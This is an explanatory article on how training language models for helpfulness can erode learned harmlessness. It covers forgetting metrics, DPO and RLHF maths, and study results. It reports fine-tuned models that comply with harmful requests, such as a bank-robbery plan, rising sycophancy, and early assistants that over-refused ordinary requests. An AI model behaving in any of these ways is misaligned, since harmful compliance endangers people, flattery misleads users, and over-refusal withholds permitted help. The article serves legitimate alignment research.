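# Catastrophic Forgetting Between Alignment Objectives in Language Models: How Training for Helpfulness Can Undo Harmlessness

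## How a language model is trained to be helpful and harmless

Catastrophic forgetting happens when later training makes a neural network lose much of what it learned earlier. It concerns developers of language models because they train one model for several aims. The model should be helpful, meaning it gives useful answers to users' requests, and harmless, meaning it does not give answers that help someone cause harm. Many developers also train it to be honest. Each aim, with its own data or way of scoring answers, is an alignment objective. Further training on one objective can weaken what the model learned for another.

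In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, how to rob a bank, and it declined. They then trained one copy of the model on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and gave another copy the same amount of training on school maths word problems. Neither dataset contained anything to suggest that robbing banks is acceptable. When asked again, the copy trained on Alpaca opened its reply with a numbered plan, starting with research into the bank's security, while the copy trained on maths problems still refused.

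### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training requires a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training data. If the aim is to imitate example answers, the loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, which is near zero for a near-certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less probable.

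Calculus supplies the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats this with the next batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The Llama model in the bank case was trained for 200 such steps, and the gradient at each step came from only eight examples. If none of the eight contains a harmful request, the loss doesn't measure whether the model would still refuse one. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula for further training, or fine-tuning, that has the same gap. The formula defines fine-tuning as finding the change in the weights that makes the new target answers as probable as possible, and it includes the earlier, safety-trained model only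 as the starting point.

### From imitation to preferences

Developers first pretrain a model on a large amount of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large pretrained Llama model the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The further training that turns such a model into an assistant is called post-training. Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can rarely check whether an answer is helpful or harmful, so supervised fine-tuning and preference training matter most here.

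Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation already described. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports about 13,000 training prompts for this step. Contractors wrote the answers for the model to imitate. SFT is limited because each example shows one good answer but not how much worse the alternatives are. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

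A reward model makes use of such comparisons. It is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair of answers in a ranking became a comparison.

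In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise

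average score − β × (divergence of the model from the reference model)

The reference is normally the model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over answers, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence. The penalty is only a loose safeguard against forgetting, because it limits divergence on the prompts in the current training set and gives no special protection to refusals. Developers can also set β very low. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

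Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(reward/β). Solving this for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt compete, that term cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's own loss yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

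loss = −log σ( β log [p(A) / p₀(A)] − β log [p(B) / p₀(B)] )

Here A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under the fixed reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

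Most experiments on forgetting run this training, or SFT, in a form called LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. Only A and B change in training. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model, and deleting BA restores it. LoRA still changes old behaviour, even though it leaves every original weight alone, because the added term changes the layer's output on every input, including harmful requests. The Llama model that planned the robbery had been trained with LoRA at rank 16.

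### Three ways to combine objectives

The most common approach is to train for one objective after another. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage Amazon recipe that starts with SFT, continues through reasoning, coding, instruction following and several kinds of tool use, and ends with RLHF. They put RLHF last because a model can most easily game the reward in that stage. They acknowledge that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same weights, so they compare the model after each stage with the model before it. Their main results include no test with harmful requests, so they don't show how the eight stages affected harmlessness.

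*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. When developers run DPO twice, the reference model usually changes too. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) use the finished model from the first stage as the reference for the second, as they say practical pipelines do. The second stage's loss then starts again at 0.69 and includes none of the first stage's comparisons.

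Developers can instead mix the objectives in a single run, either by shuffling the data together or by adding the losses with a weight:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Each training step then takes both objectives into account, but this requires having all the data from the start and choosing λ. The remaining option is to train a separate copy of the model for each objective and merge the copies afterwards. The simplest form of merging takes a weighted average of the copies' corresponding parameters. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this method along with more elaborate ones. No copy trains on another's data, but nothing in the training ensures that the averaged model behaves well.

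### The helpful and harmless comparisons

Much of the research on this subject uses HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply. The base set has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

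Bai and colleagues wrote that "helpfulness and harmlessness often stand in opposition to each other." They found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. Some of their early assistants also responded to anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. Their explanation is that flat refusals are easy to learn and score very well on harmlessness, while helpfulness is hard to learn, so training went too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Their data made this worse because crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so the model could learn from the comparisons what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. They partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness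 prompts.

Helpfulness and harmlessness probably conflict less than the coin-toss result suggests. Reward models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data learned both aims, and large models did so with little difficulty. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Bhandari and colleagues later compared the two base datasets and found that they share fewer than 1% of their prompts and contain no pair with opposite labels. A model that recognised which kind of request it faced could therefore fit nearly all of both datasets.

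Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more directly when people judge the same pair of answers on both. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collects its data this way. In its example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the full reply is judged more helpful and the refusal more harmless. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that joint training creates tension between the two aims inside a reward model. But it also reports that reward models with harmlessness training beat those with helpfulness training on helpfulness tests built around replies that look useful but mislead.

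### Measuring harmlessness

Most studies send the model a list of harmful requests and measure the share it carries out, which is called harmful compliance. Some papers call a similar measure the attack success rate. Cao and colleagues use 288 requests and let the model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each. Another language model then labels every reply as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and only compliance counts toward the score. The original Llama model complied with 0.7% of the requests, while its nine copies fine-tuned with LoRA on everyday instruction data complied with between 34% and 59%.

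Qi and colleagues use 330 requests and have GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. A reply that partly helps a criminal could count as harmful under Cao and colleagues' labels but not under this rate, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if the requests and the judge are the same.

Studies of DPO often use a preference margin, which can be measured without generating text. The researcher takes a stored pair of answers and subtracts the log probability the model assigns to the rejected answer from the log probability it assigns to the preferred one. Bhandari and colleagues then subtract the same difference for the original model and multiply the result by β. Zero means no change from the original, and a positive number means a stronger preference for the better answer than the original had. They also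 report the share of pairs that moved in the right direction, with 50% as the neutral point. The margin picks up small shifts long before any refusal turns into compliance. However, the model might never write either answer, so a shrinking margin doesn't prove that it has begun to comply.

Neither measure is reliable on its own. A model that refuses everything or produces only gibberish has a harmful compliance of zero, but it is useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down, often using requests that only sound dangerous. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests can easily rise together. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the instruction tuning that lowered attack success also raised over-refusal. A remedy for lost harmlessness that is tested only on harmful requests may simply have made the model refuse more of everything.

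### The discovery of forgetting

The idea that new training might erase old learning is much older than chat assistants. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one until it got them all right. They then trained it on the additions that involve a two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly, and it got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. They also had a network learn two lists of paired items. It could learn both lists together, but when it studied one after the other, it lost almost all of the first after an amount of practice on the second that leaves people remembering about half. Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt losses in models of recognition memory in 1990, and adding more units to the network did not help. The network's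 success in learning both lists together shows that some setting of its weights worked for both, so it had forgotten the first list rather than faced a true trade-off, in which no such setting would exist. When Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary data weakened refusals in chat models, they suggested both catastrophic forgetting and an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as possible explanations, and did not decide between them.

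## Forgetting, trade-off and alignment tax are three different things

The difference between Qi and colleagues' two explanations matters to developers. If the model forgot its refusals, a better training procedure could have kept them. If helpfulness and harmlessness inherently conflict, every procedure has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The same papers often use a third term, alignment tax, sometimes to mean forgetting and sometimes to mean a trade-off.

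### Measuring forgetting

Suppose a developer trains a model for objective A and then for objective B. The standard measure of forgetting compares two tests on A:

forgetting of A = performance on A just after training on A − performance on A after training on B

A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests after harmlessness training, and 60% after further training for helpfulness, has a forgetting score of 38 points. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for longer sequences, with the later test at the end of the sequence. A score below zero means that training on B improved performance on A. Many papers reverse the sign, so that gains on the earlier objective are positive and losses are negative, and call the result backward transfer. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) traces this measure to Lopez-Paz and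 Ranzato in 2017.

Training on a second objective can weaken or strengthen the first. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model for harmlessness and then for helpfulness on HH-RLHF, its preference margin on harmlessness fell from 0.93 to 0.71. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset with comparisons of both kinds, the same order of training raised the margin from 14.1 to 16.9. Training can also improve performance on an objective it has not yet targeted, which is called forward transfer. After training for instruction following alone, their model moved in the right direction on 84% of honesty comparisons, where 50% would be neutral.

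The score depends on what counts as performance. In another of their runs, harmlessness training cut accuracy on the earlier helpfulness comparisons from 67% to 57%, while the average helpfulness margin roughly doubled. Large gains on some pairs can raise the average even as more pairs get worse, so the same run shows forgetting on one measure and positive transfer on the other. Some researchers also subtract the final score from the model's best score on A at any point, rather than from its score just after training on A. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out that the two versions agree if performance peaks right after training on A and only declines from there. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that a method can get a low forgetting score by barely changing the weights, which preserves A very well but means the model barely learns B.

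Even a careful score doesn't explain why performance on an earlier objective fell. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that error on an earlier task can rise even when the later task has exactly the same target, if the earlier task had far more data. The definitions therefore need to account for whether different weights could have avoided the loss. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss on objective A, caused by training on objective B, that different weights would have avoided while serving B equally well. A trade-off exists when no weights can fully serve both objectives. There is no agreed threshold for a "large" loss. Bhandari and colleagues call their HH-RLHF losses partial rather than catastrophic because accuracy on the earlier objective stayed above 50%.

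### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, makes the difference exact. Let its losses be

harmlessness loss = ½(a − 1)²

helpfulness loss = ½(a + b − 3)²

Harmlessness is perfect when a = 1, and helpfulness is perfect when a + b = 3. Training starts at (0, 0). Only a affects the harmlessness loss, so harmlessness training raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0. The gradient of the helpfulness loss is the same for both weights, so helpfulness training then raises both by equal amounts until a + b = 3.

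| Stage | (a, b) | Harmlessness loss | Helpfulness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| After harmlessness training | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| After helpfulness training | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A setting that serves both | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |

Helpfulness training has returned the harmlessness loss to 0.5, its value before any training. This is forgetting, because both losses are zero at (1, 2) and so the objectives did not require the increase. Infinitely many settings satisfy a + b = 3, and gradient descent ended at the one nearest to where it started, which happens to be bad for harmlessness.

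The same geometry holds for linear models of any size. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) assume that some setting of the weights solves every task, and show that each stage of training moves the model to the nearest solution of the current task. They find that after one pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst when the tasks' solution sets meet at an intermediate angle. The lines a = 1 and a + b = 3 meet at 45 degrees. If the helpfulness loss were ½(b − 2)², the lines would meet at a right angle, helpfulness training would change only b, and the model would forget nothing.

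Evron and colleagues also prove that repeatedly cycling through the same tasks drives forgetting to zero. In the two-weight model, a second round of harmlessness and then helpfulness training ends at (1.5, 1.5), with a harmlessness loss of 0.125, and a third ends at (1.25, 1.75), with a loss of 0.03. The result depends on repetition, and they construct sequences of new tasks in which forgetting stays as bad as possible even though one solution fits every task.

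### When no weights serve both

If the helpfulness loss is instead ½(a − 3)², there is a trade-off, because harmlessness requires a = 1, helpfulness requires a = 3, and changing b helps with neither. Training for harmlessness and then helpfulness ends at a = 3, where the harmlessness loss is 2, four times its starting value. Further rounds of training only move a back and forth between 1 and 3.

Training on the sum of the two losses settles at a = 2, where each loss is 0.5. Giving harmlessness three times the weight moves the model to a = 1.5, which cuts the harmlessness loss to 0.125 and raises the helpfulness loss to 1.125. The settings from a = 1 to a = 3 form a Pareto frontier. *SAHOO* (2026) describes such a frontier between capability and alignment. A model on the frontier can gain in one only by losing some of the other, while a model inside it could improve one without losing any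 of the other. No training method can remove a trade-off, because a method only determines where on the frontier the model ends up.

A different model or different data can remove the conflict, though. Suppose b has an effect only when the request is harmful, so that the harmlessness loss becomes ½(a + b − 1)² and the helpfulness loss remains ½(a − 3)². Then a = 3 and b = −2 bring both losses to zero. The conflict arose because the original model had to treat all requests alike. Bai and colleagues found that extra weight on harmlessness reduced helpfulness accuracy less in large reward models than in small ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

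### The alignment tax

Forgetting and trade-off are explanations of a loss. Alignment tax is a name for a particular loss, whatever its explanation: the general ability that a model loses through alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after safety training

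The general score might cover factual questions, reasoning and following instructions. If a model gets worse at mathematics after learning to refuse, that loss is an alignment tax. The term does not apply when a model stops refusing after training on everyday instructions, because the model has lost harmlessness rather than general ability.

The term "alignment tax" used to be broader. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *alignment tax* defines it as anything extra it takes to make AI aligned, which would include researchers' time. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development costs and delays to deployment, and proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. The same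 source also notes that alignment training sometimes improves benchmark scores, which makes the tax negative.

Papers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable, and some build their answer into the definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes a trade-off. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same before-and-after subtraction as Sun and colleagues and calls the result catastrophic forgetting. But the subtraction only measures the size of a loss, so it can't show whether the cause was a trade-off or forgetting. Sun and colleagues are more careful, attributing part of the tax to the kind of interference that causes forgetting and listing other possible causes, such as poor data,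 badly calibrated refusals and sensitive benchmarks. Where a method lowers the tax without making the model less safe, as theirs does in some tests, the part it removes cannot have been a trade-off.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO left a model's ability to extract information intact, lowered its score on producing structured data by 3.5 points and ruined its performance on a routing task. The routing task came out worst in all eight repetitions. A single inherent conflict between alignment and ability seems unlikely to produce that pattern, but three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

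### Telling forgetting from a trade-off

Researchers can't search every setting of a model's billions of weights, so they rely on indirect tests. The most informative is joint training, which McCloskey and Cohen used on their two lists. If training a language model on both datasets together makes it as harmless as the model trained only for harmlessness and as helpful as the final sequentially trained model, then the loss of harmlessness in sequential training was forgetting.

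Real results will often combine forgetting and a trade-off. For example, if joint training reached 93% refusals with the same helpfulness as the model whose refusals fell from 98% to 60%, at least 33 of the 38 lost points were due to forgetting and at most five to a trade-off. The trade-off may account for fewer than five because joint training may have missed the best weights, through a bad choice of λ or too few harmful examples. For the same reason, a joint run that fails completely doesn't prove a trade-off. If joint training succeeds, that shows only that both aims are reachable on the requests tested.

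Reversing the order of training takes less compute but is less conclusive. In the two-weight model, the order changes the result whether the loss is forgetting or a trade-off, so a difference between orders doesn't show which one occurred. The difference is informative when one order does better on both objectives, because the other order then did worse than it had to. In Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF runs, training on harmlessness first did better on both, with final accuracies of 61.4% on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness, compared with 59.7% and 55.4% for helpfulness first. If the gap is real, at least a little of the loss with helpfulness first was avoidable. However, with 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and the paper lists only one random seed.

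Brief retraining on A tests whether most of the earlier learning remains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test. They trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored the score to about 99%. It seems unlikely that ten examples could rebuild what safety training had taught with over 100,000. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might teach a good deal of it from scratch. Training a model with no safety training on the same ten refusals would show how much.

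Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem in an experiment with invented biographies. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Even after all the training on new people, the retrained model got 96% right, so the facts must still have been in its weights.

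Quick recovery is evidence against a trade-off only if the model also keeps what it learned for B. In the second version of the two-weight model, a little harmlessness training moves the weight a from 3 back to 1, but helpfulness collapses.

### Hard cases

A model that refuses everything passes any test made up only of harmful requests, so such a test misses the complete loss of helpfulness. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that scoring AI agents only on refusal or compliance merges their competence at the task with their resistance to attackers. A test of harmful requests alone can also make an improvement look like forgetting. Suppose helpfulness training takes the model that refused everything and makes it answer 95% of harmless requests and 3% of harmful ones. The formula gives three points of forgetting on harmlessness, though nearly everyone would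 prefer the new model. This illustrates the criticism in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) that the usual measures rarely separate constructive from destructive change. A measure of over-refusal would show the improvement.

Borderline requests are harder because annotators disagree about them. Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and 70% of annotators prefer a refusal while 30% prefer a full answer. A reward model does best by giving the refusal a 70% chance of being preferred, which leaves an average loss of 0.61. No weights can do better, because the same input has opposite labels. If the harmlessness annotators all prefer the refusal and the helpfulness annotators all prefer the answer, a later helpfulness stage will reverse the model's choice. This reversal will count as forgetting under the formula, but its cause is a trade-off in the labels, and joint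 training will only reach a compromise between them. An instruction at the start of the conversation stating which policy applies would make the two inputs different and remove the conflict.

Helpful data can also, in effect, teach a model to comply with everything. A dataset might resemble the examples of Zheng and colleagues' obedient agent but contain only harmless requests. If the developer wants the model only to reproduce those examples, many settings of the weights would let it do so and still refuse to plan a robbery, so losing the refusals is forgetting. If the developer wants the model to obey every instruction, no model can do that and also be harmless, so the loss is a trade-off. Few developers want unconditional obedience, so the loss is usually forgetting, and the sensible repair is to add examples that show where compliance should end.

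### Does forgetting mean that knowledge is destroyed?

Some writers use a stronger definition. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, says that catastrophic forgetting destroys knowledge by overwriting the weights that encode it, whereas an alignment tax only suppresses knowledge that is still there. In practice, he counts a loss as alignment tax if careful prompting or a few worked examples restore the ability, and as forgetting if nothing restores it and the model has also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

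His distinction is useful for choosing a repair, since a prompt can't restore what the weights no longer hold. But it has problems as a definition of forgetting. His formula requires only that the loss on the old task rise sharply after training on the new one, which describes behaviour and doesn't show whether anything was destroyed. He also acknowledges that a model can forget while a LoRA adapter is active, although LoRA overwrites none of the original weights. Lost refusals may fit neither of his categories. Cao and colleagues could still tell from their fine-tuned models' internal states whether a request was harmful, so that knowledge was not destroyed, but no alignment constraint was suppressing it either.

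The behavioural definition, a large and avoidable drop in performance, covers all these cases. Whether the underlying knowledge survives is a separate question, and it may not have a yes-or-no answer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also taught a model invented biographies and then trained it only on new ones. With one choice of new data, recall of some of the old facts collapsed early, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the model's internal representations of the old facts together in one direction. Subtracting that shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline came from separate changes to individual facts, which built up and did not reverse. The forgetting score at any moment therefore combined the effects of hidden knowledge and eroding knowledge.

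## What training on a second objective does to the first

How much of an earlier objective survives later training depends heavily on which two objectives are involved. Bhandari and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using four datasets with two objectives each and running both orders on every dataset. After each stage, they tested the model on both objectives.

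Training used LoRA at rank 32, which adjusts about 84 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model's total. Each stage made one pass through its data, which ranged from about 2,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Every test score compares the trained model with the original Llama, so a margin of zero and an accuracy of 50% are neutral.

### Each objective damaged the other on HH-RLHF

| Training so far | Harmlessness margin | Harmlessness accuracy | Helpfulness margin | Helpfulness accuracy |
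|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Harmlessness | 0.925 | 67.0% | −0.508 | 38.1% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.707 | 61.4% | 0.283 | 57.8% |
| Helpfulness | −0.362 | 41.1% | 0.731 | 66.1% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.609 | 59.7% | 0.228 | 55.4% |

Helpfulness training removed 24% of the harmlessness margin that the first stage had built up. When the order was reversed, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin. The loss of helpfulness was far larger, although most papers on this subject focus on lost harmlessness.

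Helpfulness training also weakened harmlessness when no harmlessness stage came before it. Harmlessness accuracy was 41.1% afterward, meaning the model had moved the wrong way on about 59% of the harmlessness comparisons. The usual forgetting score would not count this, because it measures the drop from performance just after training on the earlier objective. But Llama already had safety training from Meta, so some of that may well have been lost.

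Training on one objective can also lower a model's starting score on the next, which the forgetting score doesn't measure. A fresh copy of Llama reached 66.1% on helpfulness after helpfulness training, but a copy trained on harmlessness first reached only 57.8%. The second copy gained more from helpfulness training, 19.7 points against 16.1, but it started from 38.1% because harmlessness training had already lowered its helpfulness.

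### Signal strength and compatibility

On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training, and the harmlessness margin grew. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the training signal. Many of the dataset's harmlessness comparisons pair a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and one stage of training on them produced a margin of 14.1, about 15 times the 0.9 margin on HH-RLHF. Losing a point or two would erase the HH-RLHF margin but leave most of the PKU-SafeRLHF margin.

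A strong signal can explain why accuracy held up on PKU-SafeRLHF, but not why the margin grew. The margin may have grown because the two objectives partly teach the same thing, since the preferred answers in the helpfulness data are mostly benign. Helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness accuracy on this dataset from 50% to 73.5%, the opposite of what happened on HH-RLHF. These runs can't show whether the strong signal or the compatible second objective mattered more.

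HelpSteer2 is a better test of signal strength. Its two objectives are verbosity, meaning how much detail an answer gives, and coherence, meaning how well organised it is. One stage of training produced a margin of 4.05 for verbosity and 0.93 for coherence. Training on the other objective afterwards reduced the verbosity margin by 0.27 and the coherence margin by 0.21. These losses are similar in size, but they are 7% of the verbosity margin and 22% of the coherence margin. This suggests that later training still weakens an objective with a strong signal, but by a smaller proportion.

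On UltraFeedback, training for either instruction following or honesty also improved the other. Honesty training alone improved 85.8% of the instruction-following comparisons, slightly more than the 85.1% that instruction-following training improved. Answers that score high on one quality probably tend to score high on the other, so the second stage may have acted much like a continuation of the first.

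A developer can check in advance whether two objectives are compatible by training a fresh copy of the model on the second alone and testing it on the first. In all eight of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, performance on the first objective moved in the same direction in this test as it did when the model was trained on the first objective and then the second. The size of the change was often similar.

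| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Effect of second objective alone on first margin | Change in first margin when trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | +1.32 | +2.86 |
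| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | +6.15 | +6.92 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | +7.47 | +7.78 |

If this pattern holds more widely, much of what looks like forgetting is an effect that the second dataset has on any copy of the model, whatever that copy learned before. But the pattern comes from only eight runs of one model, and the effect of verbosity on coherence was too close to zero to predict anything. Training also ranged from about 60 steps per stage on HelpSteer2 to 875 on UltraFeedback, so raw margin sizes are not comparable across datasets.

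### What an average can hide

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked each pair of answers separately, using a different margin that doesn't involve the original Llama. This margin is the average log probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. They divided the pairs into four equal groups by their margin after the first stage, then measured how much of it each group lost in the second.

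When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, helpfulness pairs lost 0.042 on average, but the loss was uneven. The quarter of pairs that the model had been least sure of lost nothing, while the quarter it had been surest of lost 0.093. Regression to the mean may account for some of this pattern, since pairs that rank in the surest quarter partly by luck tend to fall back under any further training. The pattern isn't general, though, because on UltraFeedback the surest quarter gained the most.

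In the other order, the two quarters of harmlessness pairs that the model had been least sure of each lost about 0.025 in margin, while the surest quarter lost only 0.009. These losses are smaller but possibly more worrying, because when a pair's margin is already small, a slight further loss can make the model prefer the harmful answer. On UltraFeedback, about a fifth of the pairs lost margin in the second stage even though the average margin rose steeply.

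Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make a similar argument about knowledge. If a model forgets one US president and learns about another, its score on a history test stays the same even though it has forgotten something. They therefore count the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and separately count those that went from wrong to right.

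Guessing complicates this count on multiple-choice tests. Two models that guess at random between two options will produce a change from right to wrong on a quarter of the questions, though neither knows anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options, and subtract the changes that guessing alone would produce:

forgetting from chance = (share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after

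Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. The 20% of wrong answers at the start imply lucky guesses on about another 6.7%. With 30% wrong afterwards, chance explains 6.7% × 30%, or 2 of the 10 points, which leaves 8. (The paper's own illustration with these accuracies gives about 6, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The corrected count covered almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it substantially improved performance in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. The losses were milder than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Some of the forgetting was a failure to follow the test's format. Models trained narrowly on code sometimes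 put their answers inside a program, where the scoring script could miss them.

These benchmarks test knowledge, so they don't measure how well harmlessness survives, but the method would work for refusals. If a test reports only the total, a model's harmful compliance may appear unchanged at 2% even though the model now carries out several requests it used to decline and declines others it used to carry out.

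### The direction of the second update

One possible explanation for the losses on HH-RLHF is that the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by pausing the second stage five to eight times per run. At each pause, they computed the gradient of the current objective and the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of its data, then took the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of −1 means that a step that improves one objective worsens the other, and +1 means that the same step improves both.

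The average cosine between the gradients ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs, so the gradients were almost exactly perpendicular. This held on both HH-RLHF, where each objective damaged the other, and UltraFeedback, where each helped the other. The cosine therefore doesn't distinguish harmful second stages from helpful ones, although near-zero values are evidence against directly opposed gradients as the main cause of the damage.

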